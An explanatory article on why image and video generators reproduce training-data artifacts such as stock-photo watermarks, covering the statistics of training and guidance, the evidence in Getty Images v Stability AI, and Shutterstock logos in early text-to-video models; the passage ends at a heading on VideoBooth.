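# Generative models that reproduce artifacts of their training data

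## Why a generative model learns artifacts along with content

Generative models are trained on large collections of existing pictures, video, speech or text, and they produce new examples that closely resemble the training data, including features nobody wanted copied. A user of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, asked it for a "photo of two girls hugging" and got a picture with an imitation of the Getty Images watermark, the logo that the stock-photo agency lays over its previews. The user posted the picture on Reddit, and it later became evidence in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a High Court case in London. The expert witnesses for both companies agreed that the model sometimes reproduces the logo because some of its training pictures carried it. The reproduced logo is often distorted.

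The logo is an artifact, meaning a regular feature of the training data that comes from how people made, marked or collected it, and that the developer does not want in the output. Artifacts turn up in every medium. Speech recognition models produce subtitlers' credits, language models produce cookie notices from web pages, and some chatbots name the wrong company as their maker. Much of the explanation is the same in each case, and it starts with what training rewards.

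### The training objective

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the token that came next in the training text becomes slightly more probable. After many such adjustments, the model assigns high probability to text that resembles its training text.

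Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise. Training adds random noise to a picture and has a neural network estimate that noise from the result. The penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. This task is closely related to predicting tokens. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) explains that when training draws the noise levels uniformly, the penalty corresponds, apart from some leftover terms, to a bound on the probability that the model gives to the training data. Developers often weight the noise levels unevenly to get better-looking pictures, which makes the correspondence less exact but doesn't change the aim.

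For any model that earns its score this way, standard probability theory says what the best score looks like:

average of log p_model(x) = −H(p_data) − KL(p_data ‖ p_model)

The average is taken over the training data. H measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on the model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the data's distribution and the model's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. A model therefore scores best when it matches the training distribution exactly, including how often things occur in the data, both individually and together.

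No term in that equation represents what the developer wants. Developers influence the model through their choice of data, the information that accompanies each example, and any later training on chosen examples. In the objective, a watermark and a face are both pixels to predict. The watermark may well be easier to predict, because it has nearly the same shape every time, while faces differ from picture to picture. A network that has learned that shape can lower its error on every picture that carries it.

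### The rate at which the mark appears

Suppose a share e of the training pictures carries a mark. The training distribution is then a mixture of two others:

p_data = (1 − e) p_clean + e p_marked

The best possible model equals p_data, so it draws the mark at rate e. Considering the mark alone, a model that draws it at rate q has an average score of e log q + (1 − e) log(1 − q), which is highest at q = e. If e = 10%, a model that also marks 10% of its pictures has an average penalty (the negative of the score) of about 0.33 in natural logarithms, while a model that marks only 1% has a penalty of about 0.47. A model that never draws the mark receives an infinite penalty on the first marked picture. Training therefore penalizes a model whose output is cleaner than the data and pushes it to draw the mark more often.

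Real models are finite and only approximate the optimum. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained diffusion models without prompts on celebrity portraits and on fashion photographs, generated 10,000 pictures at a time, and used an image classifier to compare how often labelled attributes appeared in the real and generated pictures. For clear-cut attributes, the average difference settled at 0.71 percentage points on the portraits and 0.98 on the fashion photographs. For attributes that shade into one another, it was 3.25 and 4.73 points at best. Part of that larger gap comes from the classifier, because many pictures fall near its dividing line for these attributes and a slight shift in the output moves many of them across it. A watermark is usually either present or absent, so it is closer to the clear-cut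 attributes.

The procedure that turns noise into pictures also affects the output. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept a Stable Diffusion model fixed, asked it for portraits of lawyers, and varied only the number of noise-removal steps. The share of men went from 94.9% to 98.7%. The rate e therefore holds exactly only for an ideal model with an ideal sampler, but it is a good first estimate for a real one.

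### Prompts

People usually give a generator a prompt, which is a form of conditioning, or extra information on which the output depends. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) also conditions its image model on the original size of each training picture. With conditioning, the mixture formula holds separately for each prompt, using the share of marked pictures among those that go with that kind of prompt. A logo that appears on 1% of a whole dataset may appear on 40% of its press photographs, and the 40% is then the relevant share when someone requests a press photograph.

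The experts in the Getty case likewise said that the likelihood of a watermark depends at least on how often it appears in the training data and on the user's prompt. Their evidence included tests by Getty's side on three early versions of Stable Diffusion, in which prompts with "vector art" produced the logo of iStock, another Getty brand, while prompts with "news photo" produced the Getty Images logo. *Hey That's Mine Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs* (2023) describes a more controlled experiment that added invisible watermarks (patterns that software can detect but people do not notice) to training pictures. When the watermark correlated with a particular feature of those pictures, the generated pictures showed the same correlation.

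For a language model, the preceding text serves as the prompt. A line such as "share this article" may be very rare in text overall but very likely after the last paragraph of a news story.

### Guidance

So far the mark appears about as often as it does in the matching data. Image generators can go well beyond that, because of a sampling method that most of them use. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced, exaggerates the difference that a prompt makes. During training the developer drops the prompt from some examples at random, so that one network learns to remove noise both with and without it. During sampling the program runs the network both ways at every step and combines the two estimates:

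guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

At w = 1 this is ordinary sampling with the prompt. Larger values overshoot, which makes pictures follow the prompt better and look better, at the cost of variety. (Ho and Salimans count from zero, so their w is one less than the w here.) The usual description of the result is a new distribution:

p_guided(x) ∝ p(x | prompt)^w × p(x)^(1 − w)

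With w above 1, the second exponent is negative, which amounts to dividing by p(x). *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes the effect as pushing samples toward the distribution with the prompt and away from the one without it. This further increases the frequency of any feature that the prompt makes more common, including marks.

Take a mark that sits on 20% of the training pictures matching a prompt and on 10% of all pictures, and set w to 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Treat the mark as a simple yes or no, independent of the rest of the picture. Among matching pictures the odds of a mark are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Among all pictures they are 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and raising one ninth to the power −6.5 is the same as raising 9 to the power 6.5. The guided odds are

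0.25^7.5 × 9^6.5 ≈ 49 to 1

or a probability of 98%. A mark on one matching picture in five ends up on nearly all of the output.

Equivalently, the guided odds equal the odds with the prompt, multiplied by (odds with the prompt ÷ odds overall)^(w − 1), so guidance amplifies the ratio between the two. If the mark is on 20% of matching pictures and also on 20% of all pictures, the ratio is 1 and guidance leaves the rate at 20%. If the mark is on 10% of matching pictures and 20% of all pictures, guidance at w = 7.5 reduces the rate to about one picture in 1,750. The effect also depends on the guidance strength, w. At w = 4, the default for the newer generator FLUX.2, a mark on 20% of matching pictures and 10% of all pictures reaches 74%.

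An experiment by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, comes close to testing this. The paper is about demographic bias, but the experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The red share rose from 20% for one digit to 80% for another and was 50% overall. Without guidance, the colour shares in the generated digits were about 2 percentage points from the training shares. The gap widened as guidance increased, with about two thirds of the change coming between the two lowest settings. The formula predicts roughly this early jump for the digits with the most uneven colour split, since a share of 80% against 50% overall already reaches 94% at w = 2 and can rise only a little further.

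They also steered a single diffusion model with two separate colour-biased classifiers, an older form of guidance. One classifier was trained on the original digits and the other on a set with the colours swapped, and the model's output shifted in opposite directions under the two. The direction of the amplification therefore depends on the guidance, and a majority in the training data does not necessarily grow. Roos and colleagues found that the strength of guidance also matters, both on coloured digits and on faces. High settings pushed a correlated attribute above its share in the data, while low settings combined with few steps left it below. I see no reason why a logo should behave differently, but all of these measurements concern colours and gender.

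The 98% is an idealization for another reason. Guidance acts at every step on noisy, half-finished pictures, and the formula describes only finished ones. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, worked out the exact distribution for samplers that add no fresh noise along the way. It is the product above multiplied by a correction:

exp( −½ w(w − 1) ∫ g² ‖difference between the two scores‖² ds )

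A score is the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. The model computes one score with the prompt and one without, and g sets the rate at which noise is added. The integral adds up how much the two scores differ along the path from noise to picture. The correction is zero at w = 1 and grows quickly with w, and it penalizes pictures whose paths pass through regions where the scores differ strongly. Whether this raises or lowers the share of marked pictures depends on whether the scores differ more along the paths of marked pictures or clean ones. The worked example gives the direction and approximate size of the effect, but its last digits are not meaningful.

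### Negative prompts

The same formula explains the remedy that users reach for first. The distribution that guidance pushes away from does not have to be the one without a prompt. As *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) notes, later work replaced it with other distributions. A negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain, is a replacement of this kind:

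p_guided(x) ∝ p(x | prompt)^w × p(x | negative prompt)^(1 − w)

If the negative prompt is "watermark" and half of the training pictures that go with that word carry the mark, the odds of a mark in the example fall from 49 to 1 in favor to about 1 in 33,000. How well this remedy works depends on how strongly the word is linked to the mark. If only 10% of the pictures that go with the negative prompt carry the mark, the negative prompt has no effect, and 98% of the generated pictures still have it. The link may be weak because captions usually describe what a picture shows, and caption writers have little reason to mention a logo on top of it.

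Users' reports in the Getty case conflict, as one would expect if the link is loose. One person wrote that using "watermark" or "text" as a negative prompt usually removed the watermark. Another used "text" as a negative prompt when asking for a Japanese temple garden and still got a faint watermark. Both reports are anecdotal, and neither user counted results.

### Memorization, invented facts and shortcuts

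Three other failures look similar but have different causes. The closest is memorization, the reproduction of a particular training example. The experts in the Getty case also used the word for watermarks, but they distinguished reproducing a whole marked picture from adding the logo to a new scene. If the training data held many copies of one marked picture, the model would memorize the whole picture, including the logo. To produce the logo on a new scene, it probably needs many different pictures and captions that share the mark. The experts cited a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues that found memorized images among those with between 200 and 3,000 copies in the training data, but they would not say whether a watermark needs as many appearances.

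Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of the same picture, reduces memorization. It does little to stop a model from learning a logo that appears on a million different photographs, because deduplication doesn't remove photographs that merely share a logo.

An invented fact is almost the reverse of an artifact. When a language model cites a journal article that never existed, it fills a familiar form with plausible details and produces something no training document contains. A model that reproduces an artifact has matched its data correctly, and a better fit would make the logo sharper. One output can involve both, though. The logo on the picture of the hugging girls faithfully imitates a pattern, but it also falsely suggests that the picture came from Getty.

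Shortcuts occur in classifiers, programs that assign labels to existing pictures, and have a longer history. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image recognition methods. They used a technique that shows which pixels a decision rests on, and found that for many horse pictures those pixels were on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which organizers and contestants had missed for years. When the tag was cut out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial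 Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from the photo site Flickr and that horse pictures in particular often had a copyright watermark.

Newer models also rely on artifacts. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner.

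A shortcut and an artifact can come from the same flaw in the data, here a tag that appears with horses. The classifier uses the tag as evidence for a label, and the problem goes unnoticed until someone checks which pixels it relies on or the tag disappears. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) points out that its own image model, trained on the same horse pictures, cannot identify which useful features its makers would reject. It is harder to say whether a generative model ever could. A classifier, at least, can work without the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a second classifier, a deep neural network, on the same pictures, and its decisions relied on the horse and rider and barely changed when the tag was removed.

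A generative model cannot ignore the tag, because its objective scores every part of the picture. An ideal model trained on those photographs and asked for a horse would put the tag on about a fifth of its pictures. If tagged pictures made up 1% of the whole training set, guidance at w = 2 would raise the tagged share of horse pictures to 86%.

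## Getty and iStock watermarks in Stable Diffusion

It is harder to establish how often a real image generator draws such a mark. The fullest public evidence comes from Getty's case against Stability AI, tried in London in June 2025 and decided by the High Court of Justice in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Both companies ran watermark experiments and called technical experts, Professor Farid for Getty and Professor Brox for Stability. The court also saw internal messages from the months when Stability's staff were trying to get rid of the logos.

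### How marked previews entered the data

Getty displays every picture on its websites with a watermark, a translucent grey banner that holds the logo and, on photographs, the photographer's name underneath. Its sister site iStock, which sells ready-made photographs and illustrations, does the same with its own logo. Only customers who buy a licence receive a copy without the watermark. Each picture also has its own web address and an "alt text", a caption in the page's code that visitors normally don't see. Anyone who collects pictures automatically from these pages therefore gets watermarked pictures with good captions.

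LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg, collected pictures this way. Beaumont (2022) explains in *LAION-5B* that the group searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for image tags with alt text. It dropped captions of fewer than five characters and files smaller than five kilobytes, then used CLIP to measure how well each remaining picture matched its caption. Discarding the poor matches removed about 90% of more than 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* describes the aim as a training set built by purely automated methods. None of these steps excludes stock-photo previews, and the CLIP comparison probably favors them because Getty's captions describe their pictures in detail.

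Stability trained every version of Stable Diffusion on parts of this collection. It admitted that the 2.3 billion English-language pairs include about 12.3 million Getty pictures, or one pair in 190. Many other sites watermark their pictures too. LAION ran its own watermark detector over the whole collection and flagged pictures that scored above 0.8. These made up 6.1% of the English pairs, 5.6% of the pairs in other languages, and 4% of the pairs whose captions had no clear language. Beaumont warned that these figures may be too high. If the English figure is right, 140 million of the English pairs have watermarked pictures, and Getty's would make up less than a tenth of them.

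The share of watermarked pictures in a particular model's training data can be very different. In February 2023 a participant in an internal Stability chat wrote that a model in training still produced clearly visible watermarks, which was to be expected because "half of the data" had them. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, inferred that about half of the training pictures for the next version carried a watermark. One possible reason for the increase from 6% is that Stability used subsets that LAION had chosen for high resolution or attractive looks, where professional stock photographs are probably overrepresented.

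Five weeks later a colleague reported that an early build of SDXL, Stability's next major model, was producing a watermark "every other generation". If that build was trained on the data discussed in the February chat, the share of its outputs with watermarks was about as close to the share of watermarked training images as the mixture formula predicts. But both figures are offhand remarks, and nothing in the messages links them. In July 2022, before the first public release, a Stability prompt engineer had estimated that something like a Getty watermark appeared on one in every 20 to 25 architectural renderings. That rate, 4% to 5%, is also close to LAION's figure, but it covers only architectural renderings.

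### How the logo comes apart from the pictures

The experts thought that a model needs many different watermarked pictures to learn the logo separately from any one scene, because only the logo stays the same across them. They wrote that a network can use most of its weights for patterns common to many pictures and fewer for individual pictures.

The experts did not know whether a model learns a watermark more easily than it memorizes a whole picture, but they thought a watermark may be harder to reproduce on purpose. Anyone who knows a memorized picture's caption can use it as a good prompt, whereas the watermark appeared with a great many captions and so has no single obvious prompt.

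The details of the generated logos fit this account. The photographer's name differs from preview to preview, and in the generated pictures it is an illegible smear. The company's logo above it is often readable, though seldom perfect. On one picture it reads "imaiges", and on another the "m" has three arches. The model seems to have learned the logo fairly well because it stays the same, but the name only as writing in a certain place.

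A test picture of spaceships has the iStock logo repeated across it, with some copies hidden behind the ships. On a real preview, the logo lies on top of everything. The model had evidently learned the repeating pattern without reliably learning that it belongs in front.

Image generators sometimes put a scrawl that resembles an artist's signature in the corner of a picture meant to look like a painting. These scrawls probably arise in the same way as the smeared names. Painters tend to sign in similar places but with different names, so a model can learn that a painting has handwriting in the corner without learning what it should spell. To produce a legible signature, the model would probably need to be trained on many signed works by the same artist.

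### Getty's experiments

Farid and Getty's solicitors entered prompts into seven versions of Stable Diffusion: 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.1 and SDXL 1.0. Version 1.6 is one of the newer versions despite its number, as Stability based it on SDXL and released it in November 2023.

Some of the prompts were long news captions copied word for word from Getty's websites, which came from Getty's complaint in a parallel American lawsuit. One describes Barack Obama reviewing troops with the French president on the South Lawn of the White House, and gives the date and the reason for the visit. Farid had ChatGPT reword some of these captions to make further prompts. Ms Varty, a witness for Getty, wrote the rest. Several imitated the style of a news caption, including one about "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur", a fictional footballer at a fictional club. Others were short and contained "news photo"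 or "vector art", phrases that she understood might produce watermarks.

The table shows the number of watermarked pictures from these tests that Getty relied on in court. Pictures in the last two columns are also counted under "Other prompts".

| Version | Copied captions | Reworded captions | Other prompts | With "news photo" | With "vector art" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
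| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| SDXL 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three "vector art" pictures carry the iStock logo, and all the others carry the Getty Images logo. The number of attempts with the older versions is unknown, so these pictures don't give a rate, and the totals of 22 for version 1.4 and 16 for version 1.3 don't show which version produces the logo more often. For SDXL and version 1.6, Getty's side made 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce watermarks and got none. Farid agreed that watermarks had become less frequent from version to version.

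The newer models still produced a few watermarks in separate tests, which Getty had run to show that the models copied its photographs. SDXL put a distorted Getty logo on a picture of Donald Glover, and version 1.6 put one on three pictures of the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. One of the Gabba prompts ended with the words "Getty Images stock photo". The other prompts were copied or reworded captions.

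Both experts said that Getty's prompts probably overestimate how common watermarks are in general. Captions from Getty's website accompanied watermarked pictures in the training data, so using them as prompts steers the model toward the part of the training distribution where watermarks are most frequent. Farid accepted that this was a reasonable explanation for the number of watermarks. Varty was also looking only for prompts that produced watermarks, and said she would have kept using one that gave ugly or ridiculous pictures as long as it gave watermarks. Brox called the tests "a proof of existence". They show that such prompts can be found, but not how often an ordinary user would see a logo.

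### Which prompts people really use

To see whether real users write prompts like Getty's, Stability randomly sampled 10,000 prompts that people entered into SDXL and version 1.6 on three days in 2025. Only one, "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched a Getty caption of five words or more, and anyone might write that phrase. Customers of Getty's own image generator entered captions more often, in about 15 of every 10,000 prompts. The judge found no evidence that Stable Diffusion users copied captions, and she disregarded the tests that used copied, reworded or imitated captions.

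She accepted the short prompts because people had used both phrases in their own prompts. One user asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for Donald Trump behind bars, "news photo", and got an image with a Getty logo. In August 2022, another user asked for vector art of a factory with carbon-capture equipment and received four pictures, at least one with a clear iStock logo.

Such prompts can produce the logo at a very high rate. In October 2022 a user wrote to Getty about a prompt that put the iStock logo on well over half of the pictures. The month before, someone had complained in a message to Stability's founder that prompts with "vector art" produced it "very frequently". The rest of the prompt also matters. When someone repeated the factory prompt and added "trending on ArtStation", which refers to a site where artists show their work, only one picture had the logo. Another user remarked that watermarks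 came up fairly often when the prompt did not specify a style. These are anecdotes from people who had noticed a problem, but they are consistent with how conditioning should work. Naming a style that is rare on stock-photo sites moves the output toward pictures that rarely have the logo.

### Stability's experiments

Stability instead tested 1,000 random prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of 2 million pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4 and the prompts users wrote for them. It made 4,000 requests to each of four models (Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1, and SDXL 1.0), and none of the resulting pictures had a watermark.

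A second test used 525 of the captions that customers had entered into Getty's own generator. Stability made 2,100 pictures with each model, except version 1.6, with which it made 2,096. It again found no watermarks, except possibly in one picture, where Farid saw two very distorted marks in the bottom right corner.

Whether version 1.4 produces watermarks depends heavily on the prompts. It produced none in 4,000 requests with random user prompts, yet Getty had 22 watermarked pictures from the same version. Stability also conceded at trial that watermarks from the version 1 models were "non-trivial".

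The experts agreed that this test probably underestimates the general rate, because DiffusionDB may be biased toward artists. People who want fantasy portraits or concept art rarely ask for a press photograph, so the sample contains too few of the prompts that produce the logo.

That reason does not explain the result for the 525 captions, which should have made watermarks more likely. The type of caption may explain the difference. Getty had picked long news captions, while nearly half of the captions from customers of its generator had fewer than ten words. A short description of a stock picture looks much like any other prompt and has a weaker link to Getty. Getty also showed the court only the pictures that had watermarks, so its captions may have failed to produce them more often than the table suggests.

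### What zero in 4,000 can exclude

A test that finds nothing still sets an upper limit. If a share p of all pictures carries the mark, and the pictures are independent of each other, the chance of finding no mark among n pictures is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^4000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/4000 = 0.075%

A true rate above about one picture in 1,300 would therefore have been likely to show itself. But the pictures were not independent, because Stability made 4,000 of them from only 1,000 prompts, or four per prompt. If one picture for "vector art spaceship" has the logo, the next one is more likely to have it too. In the extreme case, all four pictures from a prompt carry the mark or none of them does. The test then amounts to 1,000 observations, and the limit rises to 0.3%, or one picture in 330. With a correlation of 0.5 between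 pictures from the same prompt, the effective number of observations is

4000 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1600

and the limit is 0.19%. For the test with 525 captions, the same reasoning gives a limit between 0.14% and 0.57%.

These limits apply only to the population of prompts that Stability sampled. If one prompt in 2,000 contains "vector art" and half of the resulting pictures carry the iStock logo, the overall rate is 0.025%, well below what the test could detect. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would have a 61% chance of including no "vector art" prompts. A user who often asks for vector art would still see the logo in about half of those pictures.

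By October 2022, users of Stability's web service DreamStudio had made more than 170 million pictures, according to the company's founder. Even at a rate of 0.075%, nearly 130,000 of them would have had a watermark.

The judge gave the tests extremely limited weight as estimates of probability, and Brox agreed that a million samples would have been better. Stability had much better data, having stored over 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had generated. Its lawyers said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive, and Getty's lawyers did not pursue the request. A random sample of 100,000 of those pictures would have lowered the limit to about 0.003% if it contained no watermarks, and given an actual estimate if it contained any. It would also have reflected real users' prompts.

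### Filtering with a watermark detector

The most direct remedy is to filter out watermarked pictures before training. The High Court of Justice found no evidence that anyone did this for version 1.1. For version 1.2, the developers resumed training on data that excluded every picture with a watermark probability above 50%, as estimated by LAION's detector.

LAION had trained the detector on 90,000 pictures, about half of them watermarked. LAION found most of the watermarked pictures by searching an earlier collection for phrases such as "cat watermark" and "clip art watermark". The clean pictures included slides and memes, so that the detector would not mistake all text for a watermark. LAION then tried to assemble a test set but found it almost impossible to agree on what counts as a watermark. For example, people disagreed about whether small transparent text at the bottom of a picture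 was one. LAION eventually chose a model by common judgment. Beaumont described it as apparently good at spotting obvious watermarks, like those on popular stock-photo sites.

The filter therefore has no measured error rate, and a score at its 50% cut-off does not necessarily mean a 50% chance of a watermark. Half of the detector's training examples had watermarks, compared with perhaps 6% of pictures on the web. If its scores were accurate for its own examples, a web picture that scored 50% would have only about a 6% chance of being marked, other things being equal. The cut-off would then remove many clean pictures, and any watermarks left would be ones the detector barely detected. Brox could not say whether the threshold was conservative or how many marked pictures remained.

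Filtering also came late for the version 1 models. Version 1.2 continued from weights already trained on unfiltered data, and the later version 1 releases built on it. Stability trained version 2.0 from scratch and, as the judge found, had tried to filter its data, but both 2.0 and 2.1 still produced the Getty logo. One user who asked version 2.1 for a Japanese temple garden reported something like the Getty stamp on half of the pictures.

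Even a filter that caught 99% of the 12.3 million Getty pictures in the English data would leave 123,000. That is about 40 times the 3,000 copies at the top of Carlini and colleagues' range for memorized pictures, though the range may not apply to watermarks. The filter would reduce the overall share of Getty pictures from about 0.5% to 0.005%, but leave plenty from which the model could learn the logo. If the remaining pictures cluster around certain subjects, the logo stays common for prompts about those subjects, and guidance can make it more common.

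The iStock logo disappeared from Getty's tests after version 1.4. The watermark detector may have caught the logo's repeated pattern more reliably than a single banner. Version 2.0 also used a different text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers, so including "vector art" in a prompt may no longer have had the same effect.

### "Dewatermarking" before SDXL

Stability's messages from March 2023 give more detail about the work on SDXL. On March 4, someone shared a picture of a steampunk musician with a Getty watermark, made by a model still in development. According to the chat, a colleague was training a better watermark detector and the team was "currently dewatermarking", which the judge understood to mean removing watermarked pictures from the training data. One participant thought the picture was a fluke, since the team had already removed Getty's pictures, and blamed people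 who copy Getty's pictures to Pinterest.

A filter that excludes images by source, such as one that blocks Getty's web addresses, misses previews that people have reposted on other sites. LAION's deduplication also misses them because it compared web addresses, and a reposted picture has a new one. To find these copies, a filter has to recognize the watermark in the picture itself.

The same chat included a proposal to return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved state of the model, and resume training on the cleaned data. Six days later, the colleague who had seen a watermark in every other picture from the "alpha" build had not yet seen one in pictures from the newer "beta". Another tester that day kept getting watermarks, along with furniture that did not belong in the pictures. A third person suspected that the furniture was related to the "watermark killer", which the judge took to be a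 filter or a similar addition. If so, the remedy had introduced a new artifact, but the messages do not show whether this was the case.

The complaints appear to have stopped after the release of SDXL. Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter and found no example from ordinary use of SDXL or version 1.6. By one estimate, people had made 12.59 billion pictures with all variants of Stable Diffusion by August 2023, and the judge found the absence of examples striking. She inferred that the filter had been good enough to keep watermarks out of ordinary use. The absence of complaints is weak evidence by itself, since most people delete a spoiled picture, but it is stronger here because users of the older versions had complained on the same forums and Getty's 2,600 deliberate attempts had failed.

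It is less certain how much of the improvement came from filtering. Brox said he assumed the filtering had become better, but the published description of SDXL gives no details of it. SDXL also differed from its predecessors in its text encoders and in the extra information it received about each training picture, such as labels for cropping. The best evidence that cleaning the data mattered is a few testers' impressions of the change between the alpha and beta builds.

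### Who answers for the logo

Stability argued that users control the model through their prompts and are therefore responsible for the images it generates. The High Court of Justice rejected this because users do not want watermarks and cannot tell when one will appear, whereas Stability was responsible for the training data and could have filtered it. The experts' account supports the court's reasoning, since the prompt affects whether the logo appears only through an association the model learned from data the user did not choose.

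Getty won a narrow victory on trade marks. The judge found infringement by iStock watermarks from the version 1 models, when people used those models through Stability's own services, and by Getty Images watermarks from version 2. She relied on a few example pictures, could not say how many similar ones existed, and called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". The claims over SDXL and version 1.6 failed because there was no evidence that any user in the United Kingdom had received a watermark from them.

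Getty had dropped its copyright claim over the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge dismissed this claim because the model does not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the copyright appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal concerns what the model legally contains, so it is unlikely to produce new evidence about how often the logo appears.

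The American lawsuit against Stability's parent company has so far supplied the captions for Getty's tests. It may matter more for the question the London court could not decide, since the judge noted that Getty might be able to pursue a case of widespread infringement in the country where the training took place.

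## Stock watermarks and unwanted subtitles in generated video

Most of the pictures in LAION's collection had no watermark, so Stability could at least try to filter out those that did. Several developers of early video generators did not have this option because they used WebVid-10M, a public collection of almost 10 million captioned clips. The clips were previews from Shutterstock, another stock agency, and carried its logo.

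In March 2023, a user called chaindrop asked ModelScope, a new text-to-video model from Alibaba, for "Will Smith eating spaghetti" and joined the clips into a montage. New Atlas's *The beautiful, hilarious surrealism of early text-to-video AIs* shows a frame of the actor with a faint Shutterstock logo. Vice described similar watermarks across the model's video frames, and the news site Mezha (2023) traced the watermarks to Shutterstock material in the training data.

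### When every clip carries the logo

In *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe building ModelScope by adding layers to Stable Diffusion 2.1 that relate the frames of a clip to one another. Their video data came from WebVid. They took 16 frames from each clip, covering about five seconds, and kept only the middle square of the picture. Most clips measured 336 by 596 pixels, so the crop usually discarded 44% of the frame. It kept Shutterstock's logo, which is in the center, though it would have removed a logo at the far left or right.

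They also trained the model on still pictures from LAION's English collection, to preserve what Stable Diffusion had already learned. Each training step used 3,200 clips and 1,400 pictures. If 6% of the pictures had a watermark, as LAION's detector suggests, about 71% of all examples were marked. A clip enters the network as 16 frames and a picture as one, so the number of frames acts as a condition, much like a prompt. When someone asks for a video, the share of clips with a logo therefore matters more than the overall share, and it is close to 100%. The pictures taught the model what a horse looks like without a logo, but the training data had no clean video of one.

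When every training clip has the logo, prompts do little to remove it. Guidance cannot remove it because the model's estimates with and without the prompt both include it. The negative prompt "watermark" has the same problem, because clips whose captions mention watermarks have the logo no more often than the others.

According to the model card, Hugging Face's *text to video ms 1.7b*, the developers filtered pictures and videos by watermark score after pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. This may have helped with the LAION pictures, but no threshold works for WebVid, because a strict one removes the whole collection and a lenient one keeps the clips where the detector misses the logo. Since the released model still drew the logo, either most of WebVid passed the filter or the later training was too short to undo what the model had already learned.

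The usual quality scores did little to reveal the problem. One of them, the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real ones, and lower is better. On MSR-VTT, a test set from outside WebVid, ModelScope scored 550, while two earlier models scored about 1,290. A logo in the middle of the frame evidently worsened ModelScope's score much less than its other improvements helped it. If the real clips come from WebVid itself, the logo may even improve the score, because the real clips have it too.

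### Erasing the logo or adding clean clips

Developers who cannot discard watermarked clips can try to erase the watermark. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), of Peking University and Microsoft, did this in *Swap Attention in Spatiotemporal Diffusions for Text-to-Video Generation*. They ran WebVid through E2FGVI, a program that fills in missing parts of a video, and trained a generator on the result. The generated videos had blurry patches where the logo used to be, because E2FGVI had left a blur in the same place on clip after clip and the generator learned the blur as it would have learned the logo.

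Wang and colleagues had more success when they added new data, 130 million clips from YouTube. They used a captioning model, BLIP-2, to describe the middle frame of each clip. They also kept WebVid in the training data because people had written its captions, which resemble users' prompts more than BLIP-2's captions do. If they sampled clips in proportion to the size of the two collections, WebVid supplied about 7% of the training clips. Its share could be much higher among clips with captions that resemble a user's prompt. The logo is nonetheless absent from the examples they show, but they did not count how often it still appeared.

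The new data also improved the FVD from 475 to 430, even though the real clips in that comparison came from WebVid and carried its logo. The generator's sharper, more detailed pictures more than made up for any loss from leaving out the logo.

A much smaller amount of new video may be enough to stop an existing model from generating watermarks. *FETV* (2023), a benchmark for text-to-video models, describes ZeroScope as a watermark-free model that started from ModelScope's weights. ZeroScope's developers trained it further on 9,923 clips and 29,769 frames, while WebVid has about a thousand times as many clips. The additional training could be short, probably because the model had already learned how things look and move, and none of the new clips had watermarks. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all the weights, however, so the model may also drift toward the subjects and style of the new clips.

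### VideoBooth's removal module

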